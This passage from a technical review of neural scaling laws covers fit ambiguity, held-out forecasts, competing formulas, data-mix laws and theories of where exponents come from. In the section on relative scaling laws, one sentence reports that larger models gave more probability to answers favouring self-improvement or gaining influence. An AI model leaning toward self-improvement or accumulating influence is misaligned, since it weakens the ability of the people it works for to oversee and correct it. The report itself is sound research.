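Kricheli and colleagues also drew subsets of runs from ten public releases, some with models above 1 billion parameters. Varied subsets predicted better than fixed-ratio subsets in 50% of the comparisons, and in 47% on the five releases with fully trained models. At 1 billion parameters and above, none of the fixed-ratio subsets used just one ratio, and in the fully trained releases no subset of either kind passed the test, so these releases offered no comparison between a sound design and a clearly bad one. Kricheli and colleagues also note that they tested only one architecture, English text, one training recipe and pre-training loss. Their proof that varied designs predict better covers only ladders with a single ratio. The algebra for a single ratio holds at any scale, but how much a wider range of ratios improves predictions for large models is still unknown.

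### Different curves that fit almost equally well

Even runs with varied ratios may fit more than one curve. A curve with a high floor and steep exponents can pass through the same points as one with a low floor and shallow exponents, and the two may diverge only beyond the largest run.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such curves diverge on four published ladders, including one from Meta's Llama 3 project and a reconstruction of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each ladder in the usual way, searching from 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter.

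The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two extreme curves by a factor of 14 on the ladder with the least disagreement and 146 on the ladder with the most. The search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges may be wider.

Some of this spread comes from poor optimization. In the usual fits, the fitting error, which the fitting program minimizes, was 2% to 180% above its lowest possible value. A better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also constructed an artificial ladder on which two curves both came within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error. At 300 times the ladder's largest compute, their estimates of the required compute differed by a factor of 75. Careful optimization therefore may not remove the ambiguity, though this example doesn't show how often that happens with real runs.

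With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, a 14-fold difference in compute at 300 times Chinchilla's budget changes the loss by only about 2%. A forecast of loss can therefore be accurate to within a few percent while a forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

To find the full range of near-equal fits, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible constants into boxes, each covering a range of values for every constant. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss of every run. The lowest and highest corners of a box then give the lowest and highest loss that any curve in the box predicts for a given run.

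Suppose the measured loss of a run is 3.0 and the curves in a box predict between 3.2 and 3.6. Every curve in that box misses the run by at least 0.2. Adding up these smallest possible misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the box's fitting error. If that bound is higher than the error of a fit the program has already found, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation for each half.

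To find the highest forecast that a near-equal fit could give, the program first checks the boxes with the highest predictions at the target scale. It discards those that cannot fit the runs within a chosen tolerance, and stops when the remaining box with the highest prediction lies entirely within the tolerance, apart from a small margin. A similar search finds the lowest forecast. Each search took less than a minute for a formula with three constants. The Chinchilla formula has five, and searching it this way required too much computation at the required tolerances, so the results for the four published ladders come from an ordinary search.

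The resulting envelope contains every curve that fits within a tolerance the analyst picks, but it is not a probability interval, because the curves have no probabilities attached to them. The same tolerance can be strict for one ladder and loose for another. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 50 runs with normally distributed noise, a 95% interval for a prediction would include curves whose squared error is up to about 8% above the minimum. With 500 runs, the limit would be about 0.8%. A 1% tolerance therefore gives an envelope narrower than the 95% interval with 50 runs and slightly wider with 500.

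Mlodozeniec and Frei also point out that each ladder is a single random sample. Training the same models again with new random seeds would give slightly different losses and so a different envelope. Every curve in the envelope uses the same formula, so if that formula is wrong, the envelope can miss the true loss.

### The Chinchilla refit and what papers leave out

The best-known published fit, by Hoffmann and colleagues, had this kind of problem. Besiroglu and colleagues, whose *Chinchilla Scaling* supplied the refitted constants used above, tried to reproduce the fit from reconstructed data and could not recover the published constants. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary of the replication, the published constants fitted the reconstructed runs poorly. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because the optimizer had stopped too early when Hoffmann and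 colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data.

The published constants also fit poorly with the study's best-known advice. At Chinchilla's compute budget, they give an optimal model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 93 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Rounding could explain part of the gap, because changing the exponent for the best model size by just 0.005, with the coefficients fixed, changes the recommended ratio at that budget by a factor of about 1.7.

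The refit changed the fitted constants, raising the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.366, but according to *Skaling* it reaffirmed the practical rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached that rule by two other methods that did not depend on the faulty fit. Their design passes Kricheli and colleagues' test by a wide margin, so it did not cause the error.

Outsiders can catch such errors only if they have the data. Li and colleagues recorded what the 51 papers in their survey disclosed.

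| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of how the authors fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| The models' scores or the models themselves | 17 |

For two-thirds of the papers, people outside the project must reconstruct the data before they can refit the curve or search for alternatives. Fifteen papers don't report how they counted parameters or compute, and Porian and colleagues found that this choice could change a slope substantially.

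A paper can show how uncertain its constants are by reporting intervals for them. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens. They reported 95% intervals of 90 to 676 for A and 7,677 to 34,475 for B.

Intervals this wide can occur even with good data. A is the penalty for a model with a single parameter, about seven orders of magnitude below Qin and colleagues' smallest model, so a slight change in α changes A greatly. The penalty at a model size inside the ladder is more useful to report, because the runs determine it much more precisely.

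### Predicting runs that the fit has not seen

Ambiguous constants matter only if their possible values give different answers to the question at hand. The most direct check on a loss forecast is a held-out test, in which the analyst fits the curve to the lower-compute runs and predicts the loss of the higher-compute ones.

A test result means little unless we know how much larger the predicted runs are than the largest run in the fit, and how much error a simpler prediction method would have. Loss changes so slowly with compute that even a crude guess can come within a few percent of the actual loss.

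In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) ran an unusually clean test on particle physics models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, with budgets of at most 3 × 10^18 operations. They trained five larger models only after making this fit, using up to 113 times that maximum.

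| Parameters | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | -0.66% |
| 35 million | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | -0.02% |
| 397 million | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | -0.22% |

All five predictions were within 1% of the measured losses, but those losses differ from one another by only about 3.5%. Guessing the average of the five for every model would have given an average error of about 0.9%, compared with 0.26% for the formula. The formula did forecast something, because nobody could have known that average beforehand, but it reduced the error by a factor of less than four.

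The errors are also larger relative to the improvement from scale. Between the 35-million and 397-million-parameter models, the loss fell by 0.0123, while the formula predicted a drop of 0.0165. The largest error is equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute.

The forecasts succeeded even though the runs left several constants undetermined. A change in A could be almost offset by a change in α, so α could have been anywhere from 0.14 to 0.29, and the floor could have been anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. The runs did determine that the parameter penalty was 0.057 at 6.6 million parameters, a size within the ladder, and the loss forecasts depended mostly on quantities like this one.

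The same fit is less reliable for other purposes. It gives a compute-optimal size for the whole dataset at or below 100,000 parameters, smaller than any model in the ladder. Uslu and colleagues treat that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it depends on the poorly determined α. They are more confident in the broader conclusion that extra compute should go mostly into data.

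### Comparing formulas on the same runs

The Chinchilla formula adds the penalties for size and data separately, so the benefit of extra parameters never depends on the amount of data. *Skaling*, from researchers at Meta, tests that assumption. When its authors fitted the Chinchilla formula to a grid of runs, the errors were small in the middle and grew toward the corners, where models had far too much or far too little data for their size. Predictions were too high in some corners and too low in others, which suggests that the formula leaves out an interaction. They propose raising the sum of the two penalties to a power:

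L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. The researchers' fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on two grids of runs. One is Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs of language models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. The other is SK-Grid, which they trained themselves. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula predicted about as well as the Chinchilla formula.

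Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compare six formulas on nine datasets, including Farseer. Their own formula has eight constants. It caps the predicted loss at that of a model that has learned nothing, and adds a penalty for models that are too large for the amount of distinct data. They held out roughly the tenth of the runs that used the most compute and, in a separate test, the runs with the most data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests.

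The table gives typical errors for three formulas. The Farseer formula, published with the dataset of the same name, has nine constants and lets the effect of data depend on model size.

| Source and data | Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | Farseer formula | The source's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skaling*, Farseer data | 36 runs with larger models | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| *Skaling*, Farseer data | 112 runs, the 8 most expensive at each of 14 ratios | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
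| *Skaling*, SK-Grid | 3 runs at about ten times the grid's largest compute | 5.2% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| *Skaling*, SK-Grid, fitted to its cheap edges only | The same 3 runs | 14.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Bryant and Liu, Farseer data | Most expensive tenth | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Bryant and Liu, Hoffmann and colleagues' data | Most expensive tenth | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Bryant and Liu, small models trained on children's stories | Most expensive tenth | 17% | 13% | 18% |

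(*Skaling* reports average percentage errors, while Bryant and Liu report root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, so only figures within a row are comparable.)

The ranking of the formulas depends on which runs the analyst holds out. On the Farseer data, the Farseer formula did worse than the Chinchilla formula at predicting larger models but much better at predicting the runs that used the most compute at each ratio. Some of the Farseer formula's errors may come from the fitting, since its nine constants are hard to fit. *Skaling* tried several optimizers, including the one published with the formula, without getting a much better result.

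In Bryant and Liu's comparison, their formula was off by 18% when predicting the runs that used the most compute on the children's stories, while an older formula designed for repeated data was off by 8%. On a small image-recognition dataset, the Chinchilla formula predicted the runs with the most data more accurately than theirs. The Farseer formula, which was designed for language models, missed the losses there by a factor of about four.

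The fourth row of the table shows that a good design can still predict poorly if the formula is wrong. For that test, *Skaling* used only the low-compute edges of its grid, which contain small models with varying amounts of data and models of varying size with little data. This design separates the effect of size from that of data and used about a fifth of the compute of the full grid. But it includes no large models trained on a lot of data, so predictions for those models depend entirely on the formula. The Chinchilla formula's error nearly tripled, from 5.2% to 14.6%. Kricheli and colleagues' test could not have detected this problem, because it assumes that the formula is correct.

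In the test with 14 ratios, *Skaling* also fitted a simple baseline, a separate power law of loss against compute at each ratio. Its average error was 1.0%, less than half that of the Chinchilla formula, and close to the compute-optimal ratio it was more accurate than every joint formula. A curve fitted at one ratio cannot predict loss at another, but it may be the better forecasting tool for developers who have already chosen their ratio.

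Kricheli and colleagues report that eight versions of a scaling law failed to outperform a naive baseline in DataDecide, a study whose runs all used 100 tokens per parameter. The baseline was built from models of a single size.

Formulas that predict loss about equally well can still disagree about other things. On SK-Grid, the estimated floor was 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with the new one. *Skaling* explains that no run came close enough to the floor to determine its value, so a change in k can offset a change in the floor. On the Farseer data, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differs about tenfold between the two formulas at ten times the compute of the largest runs. Accurate predictions of held-out loss are therefore only weak support for a claim about the floor or the best way to allocate a compute budget.

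In both comparisons, researchers tested their own formula on runs that had already finished. *Skaling* also used the Farseer data to look for the interaction that motivated its formula, so the formula's success on that data is less surprising than its success on SK-Grid. Uslu and colleagues' test is stronger in this respect because they fixed the formula and its constants before training the five larger models.

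### What a passed test covers

A formula that passes a held-out test has held for one recipe over the range tested. A pass at 113 times the fitted compute is good evidence for a forecast at 50 times and weaker evidence for one at 10,000 times. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude one can safely extrapolate a scaling law.

The held-out runs use the same recipe as the fitted runs, so the test cannot show that another recipe would follow the same curve. They also share the same confounders, as the invented laboratory's largest run did. Bryant and Liu state that their fitted constants depend on data, architecture and training settings, and they advise refitting whenever any of these changes.

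*Skaling* shows that a formula can work for two recipes even if its constants don't carry over from one to the other. The same formula predicted results for larger models, or for training on more data, to within 1% on both of the paper's grids, but α was 0.32 on the Farseer data and 0.73 on SK-Grid. When data is plentiful, the parameter penalty shrinks with an exponent of α × k, which is about 0.13 on Farseer and 0.23 on SK-Grid. Making a model a hundred times larger would therefore cut that penalty to about 55% of its starting value on Farseer and 35% on SK-Grid. As compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter falls on one grid and rises on the other.

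## Repeating the fit on different training data

Farseer and SK-Grid come from different recipes, so the gap between their constants doesn't show how much the training text contributed. To measure that, developers have to train a second ladder on another mix of data and keep the architecture, training settings and test text the same. The test text has to stay fixed because some text is easier for any model to predict.

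### What to look for in the second ladder

A new data mix can change the coefficient, the exponent or the floor of the curve. A change in the coefficient alone causes the least trouble, because the mix with the lower loss in small runs also has the lower loss in large ones. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^-0.15 on both mixes and the new mix has a 10% lower coefficient. Matching the new mix's loss with the old mix then takes about twice the compute at every scale, since (1/0.9)^(1/0.15) is about 2.

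If the floor or the exponent changes, the ranking can reverse. Here are two invented mixes, with C as a multiple of the smallest run's compute:

Mix A: L = 2.00 + 0.80 × C^-0.15

Mix B: L = 1.90 + 1.00 × C^-0.15

Mix A might be a narrow, heavily filtered collection that small models learn from quickly, while mix B might be a broader collection that covers more of the material in the test text.

| Compute | Loss on mix A | Loss on mix B | Better mix |
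|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.90 | A |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.61 | A |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 2.25 | B |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 2.15 | B |

A developer whose ladder stopped at 10 would choose mix A, which is the worse choice at 10,000. Different exponents can also reverse the ranking. A mix with a loss of 2.00 + 0.90 × C^-0.17 has a higher loss than mix A at first, but a lower one beyond about 360 times the smallest run's compute.

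The gap between two curves can shrink even if they never cross. If two mixes have the same floor and exponent but coefficients of 0.80 and 0.90, their curves never cross, yet the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.07 over the first tenfold increase in compute. Between A and B, it falls from 0.10 to 0.04. An analyst with only one pair of curves would need to know the floors to tell these cases apart, and ladders often determine the floors poorly.

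Plotting the losses on one mix against the losses on the other avoids this problem. Each point is a pair of runs with the same model size and the same number of tokens. If the exponents are equal, the points lie on a straight line whatever the floors are. For the two mixes above, the line is L_B = 1.25 × L_A - 0.60, which puts the crossing point at a loss of 2.40. A bend in the line means the exponents differ. Compute doesn't appear in the plot, so an error in counting it can't cause the bend.

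This plot can miss a small difference between exponents. If the exponents were 0.15 and 0.17, the points from a hundredfold range of compute would stray from a straight line by only about 0.005, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

### How often small runs pick the wrong data

Some changes in training data barely affect the fit. Porian and colleagues' corrected ladder gave nearly the same exponent for the best model size on both of their web-text collections.

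*DeepSeek LLM* (2024), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gave an early warning that the best division of compute between model size and data depends on data quality, with better data favouring larger models. König and colleagues cite the report as a success because DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite it as one of several papers reporting that such laws hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same.

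*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of training data. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text collections with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. The collections differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, the researchers identified which one gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, based on average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They then checked whether results from smaller models could have predicted the better collection.

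Ranking the collections by the scores of their 150-million-parameter models alone ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. All runs used 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter run used roughly 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run.

The alternative method fitted a curve, L = E + A/C^α, for each collection, converted the predicted loss into accuracy with an S-shaped function, and chose the collection with the highest predicted accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, using models of three or more sizes. None led to better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same compute.

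This result is surprising if you expect collections to cross often, because a fitted curve can predict a crossing, unlike a ranking at a single size. One explanation is that most pairs don't cross between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so estimating a separate slope for each collection adds error without adding much information. Noise also explains some of the errors. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to 2 percentage points for some collections, so the 20% of pairs that the small models got wrong include near-ties as well as real reversals.

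The test is hard on scaling laws partly because they had to predict benchmark accuracy, and a good forecast of loss could still convert to a wrong forecast of accuracy. The benchmarks also differed enormously in how much compute it took to tell which training data was better. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs could predict the ranking with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the ranking better than trivial guessing were partly trained versions of the target models.

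Magnusson and colleagues set the batch size and learning rate by rules based on model size, partly taken from Porian and colleagues' work, so that poor settings wouldn't distort the comparison. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested how such settings affect the ranking of datasets by varying the batch size, the learning rate, the number of tokens per parameter and weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters toward zero). The ranking was most sensitive to the learning rate, and even minor changes to it could reverse the conclusion from small runs.

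The paper's explanation concerns what happens in a single training step. When the step is tiny, the change in test loss depends mainly on whether the training data pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the test text. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss matters too, because a step can overshoot. Suppose that a step of size η changes the test loss by -1.0η + 5η² on one dataset and by -0.8η + 2η² on another. At η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 against 0.0078. At η = 0.1, the second does, by 0.06 against 0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

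A reversal between a small run and a large one may be unrelated to scale. If the learning rate also changed with size, as it usually does, the analyst has to repeat the small runs at several learning rates before attributing the reversal to the data.

### Formulas that include the data mix

If the curve depends on the data in a known way, developers don't need a new ladder for every mix. Two papers from 2026 try to work out that dependence.

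Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, deal with quality and repetition together. Good text is scarce, so a training run that favours it has to use it many times, and each repetition teaches the model less. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, sorted English web text into six buckets, from the best 5% to the worst 20% by quality score. They then replaced compute with an estimate of the information that a model gains from the buckets:

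information = sum over buckets of f × M × log K × (1 - e^(-λR / log K))

K is the total number of training tokens. M is the number of distinct tokens that the run takes from a bucket, and R is the average number of times it uses each one. The weight f is the value of a token, which falls by about 60% from each bucket to the next. λ sets how quickly the model uses up repeated text, and it rises with the logarithm of model size, measured as compute per token. The loss then follows a power law:

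L = 3.74 × information^-0.0441

The bracketed term in the formula produces the diminishing returns. If λ / log K were 0.1, ten passes over a bucket would extract 63% of its information and twenty passes would extract 86%, so doubling the passes would extract only about 37% more.

Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs, which covered nine model sizes, from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on each of three data mixes. The mix with the most high-quality text took 80% of its tokens from the best 5% of the source, which meant repeating that text about 16 times. The loss is an average over five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, rather than the loss on general text.

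An ordinary power law in compute fitted runs of this size well but predicted losses that were too low for larger models. This error is important to check for in any ladder that repeats its data, because it doesn't show up in the fitted range.

The information law had an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96% on mixes and model sizes outside the fit. The largest test model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 425 billion tokens, so the law held across roughly a sixfold increase in model size. The test mixes stayed much closer to the fitted ones. The fitted mixes left out the worst bucket, and the best bucket supplied 80%, 48% or 24% of their tokens. In the two new mixes that Liu and colleagues used for the larger models, the best bucket supplied 66% and 38%, which fall between those values. Every mix also drew on the same web text, sorted into the same buckets, so these tests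 don't show whether the law holds for code, books or another language.

The low error is also weak evidence that the law can choose between mixes. Liu and colleagues tested the law on 25 random mixes at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted and measured losses correlated at 0.76. The predictions accounted for about 58% of the variation among the mixes, which is useful for narrowing a search but would misrank many mixes with similar losses. A mix chosen using the law did beat the preset mixes in a test with 2.5-billion-parameter models.

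The law also implies that the best mix changes with scale. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of source text, as training grows from 300 billion to 1 trillion tokens, the recommended share of the best bucket falls from 55% to 40% and that of the third bucket rises from 0.4% to 21%. These shares are calculations from the fitted law, and Liu and colleagues did not train the models to confirm them.

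Other researchers have tried to predict the effect of mixing different kinds of text, such as code and encyclopedia articles. An earlier formula, the additive law of Shukor and colleagues, treats the mix as a change in the floor:

L_i = E_i + (a term that depends only on the mix) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L_i is the loss on one kind of text, or domain. The gap between any two mixes is then the same at every scale, and the best mix for a small model is also the best for a large one.

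Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, let the mix interact with scale:

L_i = c_i × x_i^(-b_i) + A_i × (D × h_i)^(-a_i) + E_i

Here h_i is the domain's share of the training data, and x_i is the part of the model's capacity that goes to that domain. Dai and Zheng assume that all domains share some basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has rare skills of its own. A model of limited size learns the skills that reduce its training loss most, so raising the share of code leaves less capacity for the rare skills of the other domains. This competition for capacity determines x_i. The second term is the error from seeing too few examples, and it shrinks as the domain's own data grows.

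They tested the formula on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens from a different random mix of 17 domains. On mixes left out of the fit, its average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law and 3% to 7% for three other formulas. It also needed only 85 constants, while the additive law needed 595.

To test the formula across scales, Dai and Zheng fitted it to small models, used it to choose a mix for a larger model, and trained that model. One experiment used four domains and went from 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens to 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. Another used seven domains and went from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. Both times, the mix that the formula recommended for the larger scale beat the mix it recommended for the smaller one. In the seven-domain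 test, it also matched a mix from the additive law, even though that law's fit had included runs at the larger scale.

This is better evidence than a low error on past runs, because the formula had to predict how the best mix would change with compute. But compute increased only about 7-fold and 25-fold, and the experiment measured how well the chosen mixes performed, not how accurate the predicted losses were. Every test mix combined domains already in the fit. Dai and Zheng leave predictions for unseen domains and downstream tasks to future work.

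### The slope also depends on the test text

Even for one set of models, the exponent depends on the text used to measure the loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 85 on each of three datasets, at matched compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. They found the best model size at each budget, then compared how quickly those models improved on different test sets.

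If the loss on each test set falls as a power of compute, so does the ratio of the two losses:

L_1 / L_2 = γ × C^(β_2 - β_1)

γ is the starting disparity, and β_1 and β_2 are the exponents for the two test sets. The gap narrows if the test set that starts out worse has the larger exponent, stays constant if the exponents are equal, and widens otherwise.

Held and colleagues found all three. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, the gaps between subjects narrowed. For models trained on openly licensed text, the humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics, but at 10^20 operations every subject group was within 5% of science and mathematics. When they compared written English from other countries with United States English, the outcome depended on the country.

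| English from | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Singapore | Roughly constant |
| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9% |

The ranges in the table cover the three training collections. The direction of change was the same on all three, but its size varied by up to almost threefold. The sign of a relative slope may therefore be more stable than its value when the training data changes. The slopes also correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country (0.82 to 0.84), but that comparison uses only ten regional collections.

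Some of the curves crossed within the range of the experiment. On the openly licensed text, models did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English at first, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10^19 operations. Aggregate loss shows neither this reversal nor which kind of scaling is responsible. When Held and colleagues increased only the model size, the gaps between regions shifted much as before, but when they increased only the training data, the curves stayed almost parallel. Conclusions about the same test sets can thus depend on whether a ladder increases model size or training data.

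On a set of questions about AI risk, even the direction of the trend varied with the type of answer. Larger models gave higher probability to answers that favoured self-improvement or gaining influence, but the same or lower probability to answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction.

The same algebra makes it possible to predict the loss on one dataset from the loss on another. Eliminating compute from the two power laws gives

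L_1 = constant × L_2^(β_1/β_2)

For models trained on Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text and machine-written rephrasings, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the hundredfold range of compute, and the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a fitted 1.61. The ratio of the exponents is about 1.5, so when the science and mathematics loss is 10% lower, the humanities loss is about 15% lower. An analyst with a new model could measure one loss and estimate the other without knowing how much compute the developers used.

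Such a prediction is safe only near the fitted range. Neither power law has a floor, so the curves continue past the point where they meet. With these numbers, they would cross at about twice the largest compute in the study, and by 10^22 operations the formula would put the humanities loss 17% below the loss on science and mathematics. Held and colleagues did observe convergence within their data, but their formula gives no reason to expect the losses to stay equal. Giving each dataset its own floor would be more realistic, but it would require estimating two more constants from the runs.

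*Meta-Scaling Laws*, with its correction for lost information, carries predictions from one dataset to another by a different route.

### What theory says about where to expect stability

If analysts could derive an exponent from the training text, they could predict which changes to the data should alter it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives such a derivation for the case where the model and compute are ample, so data is the only bottleneck.

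The argument starts from the distance over which a model can use correlations between words in a text. These correlations weaken with distance n as n^-β. A sample of P tokens has random noise of about P^-0.5, so the model can detect correlations only where n^-β exceeds P^-0.5. The longest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).

Seeing further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls toward its limit as n^-γ. (This β and γ are properties of the text, unrelated to the constants with the same names above.) Putting the longest usable distance in for n gives

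reducible loss ∝ P^(-γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues obtained the constants in this exponent without fitting the learning curve it is supposed to predict. They measured β by counting how often tokens occur together, and estimated γ from how the losses of trained models fall as the models see more of the preceding text.

| | TinyStories (machine-written children's stories) | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
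|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Reducible loss left after 100 times the data | 43% | 52% |

The predictions agreed with the curves of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. On TinyStories, the confidence intervals overlapped for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points, and on WikiText they overlapped for all 8.

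If the theory is right, the data exponent is a property of the training text, and developers should expect to refit it when they change the data mix. Cagnetta and colleagues conjecture that many deep architectures share the same exponent for a given text and differ only in their coefficients. This dependence on the text contradicts the hypothesis in *Neural Scaling Universality* that neither data nor architecture changes the exponents.

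The evidence that the exponent depends on the text is weaker than the close match suggests. The two predicted exponents differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times their combined standard error, so two texts are not enough to show that the exponent varies. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones, and the researchers used the short-distance value. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context at the largest data size, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. γ is also estimated from the losses of the networks that the theory describes, so it is not fully independent of them, although several architectures gave consistent values.

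Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, challenge the idea that power laws in performance must come from power laws in the data. They generated sequences by moving at random along the links of a network with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 randomly placed links. Neither the links nor the sequences contain a power law. The loss of small language models trained to predict the next node still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted the same losses worse, with a squared error about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

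If a power law appears even when a model learns random walks, finding one in a ladder provides almost no evidence that its constants will carry over to other data, though many readers of scaling plots make that inference.

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved from random walks toward real language in steps. They generated the simplest text from a table of which word follows which, and the next two datasets from small language models with one and two layers.

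| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web text | 0.35 | 0.51 |

As the text became more complex, the exponent for model size fell by almost two-thirds, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. But the last row, for web text, used a different rule for scaling the initial parameters and learning rates with model width. With the rule used in the other rows, web text gave an exponent of about 0.5 for model size, the same as text from the two-layer model. The change in data therefore clearly lowered the exponent between word pairs and the one-layer model's text, but most of the remaining difference comes from the training method.

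Cagnetta and colleagues expect the data exponent to depend on the text, but in Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments it barely changed across text of very different complexity, while the size exponent did change. Their values for the data exponent also differ, at 0.14 to 0.19 and about 0.5 respectively. Part of that gap may come from how they treat the loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues subtract a fitted floor and show that omitting it can halve an exponent, while the rescaling that Cagnetta and colleagues apply to their curves assumes that the loss can fall toward zero. Measuring both text statistics and both exponents on the same set of mixes, with one treatment of the floor, would show which account is more accurate.

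## Repeating the fit with different architectures and training methods

Developers can also keep the training text fixed and train a second ladder with another architecture or training method. They usually compare the two curves by how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new method's loss. Forecasters need to know whether that ratio stays the same as models grow.

### Constant savings and growing savings

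Suppose the reducible loss is A/C^α with the old method and A'/C^α' with the new one, and both curves have the same floor. Setting the two losses equal gives

saving = (A/A')^(1/α) × C^(α'/α - 1)

where C is the compute spent with the new method. If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, and the saving is the same at every scale:

saving = (A/A')^(1/α)

If the new exponent is larger, the saving grows with compute, and the new method is a scale-dependent improvement.

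Suppose the old method has an exponent of 0.15. One new method lowers the coefficient by 10%, as in the earlier example with two data mixes. Another keeps the same coefficient but raises the exponent by 10%, to 0.165.

| Compute, as a multiple of the smallest run | Saving from the lower coefficient | Saving from the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 (none) |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 7.9 |

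At 1,000 times the smallest run's compute, the two new methods have almost identical loss, so a comparison at that size alone can't distinguish them. In the smallest run, the method with the higher exponent appears to give no benefit.

A lower floor can also make the saving grow, even if the exponents are equal, because the old method needs more and more compute as it gets close to its own floor.

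### From LSTMs to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for scale-dependent improvements in the history of language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to find out which methods were responsible.

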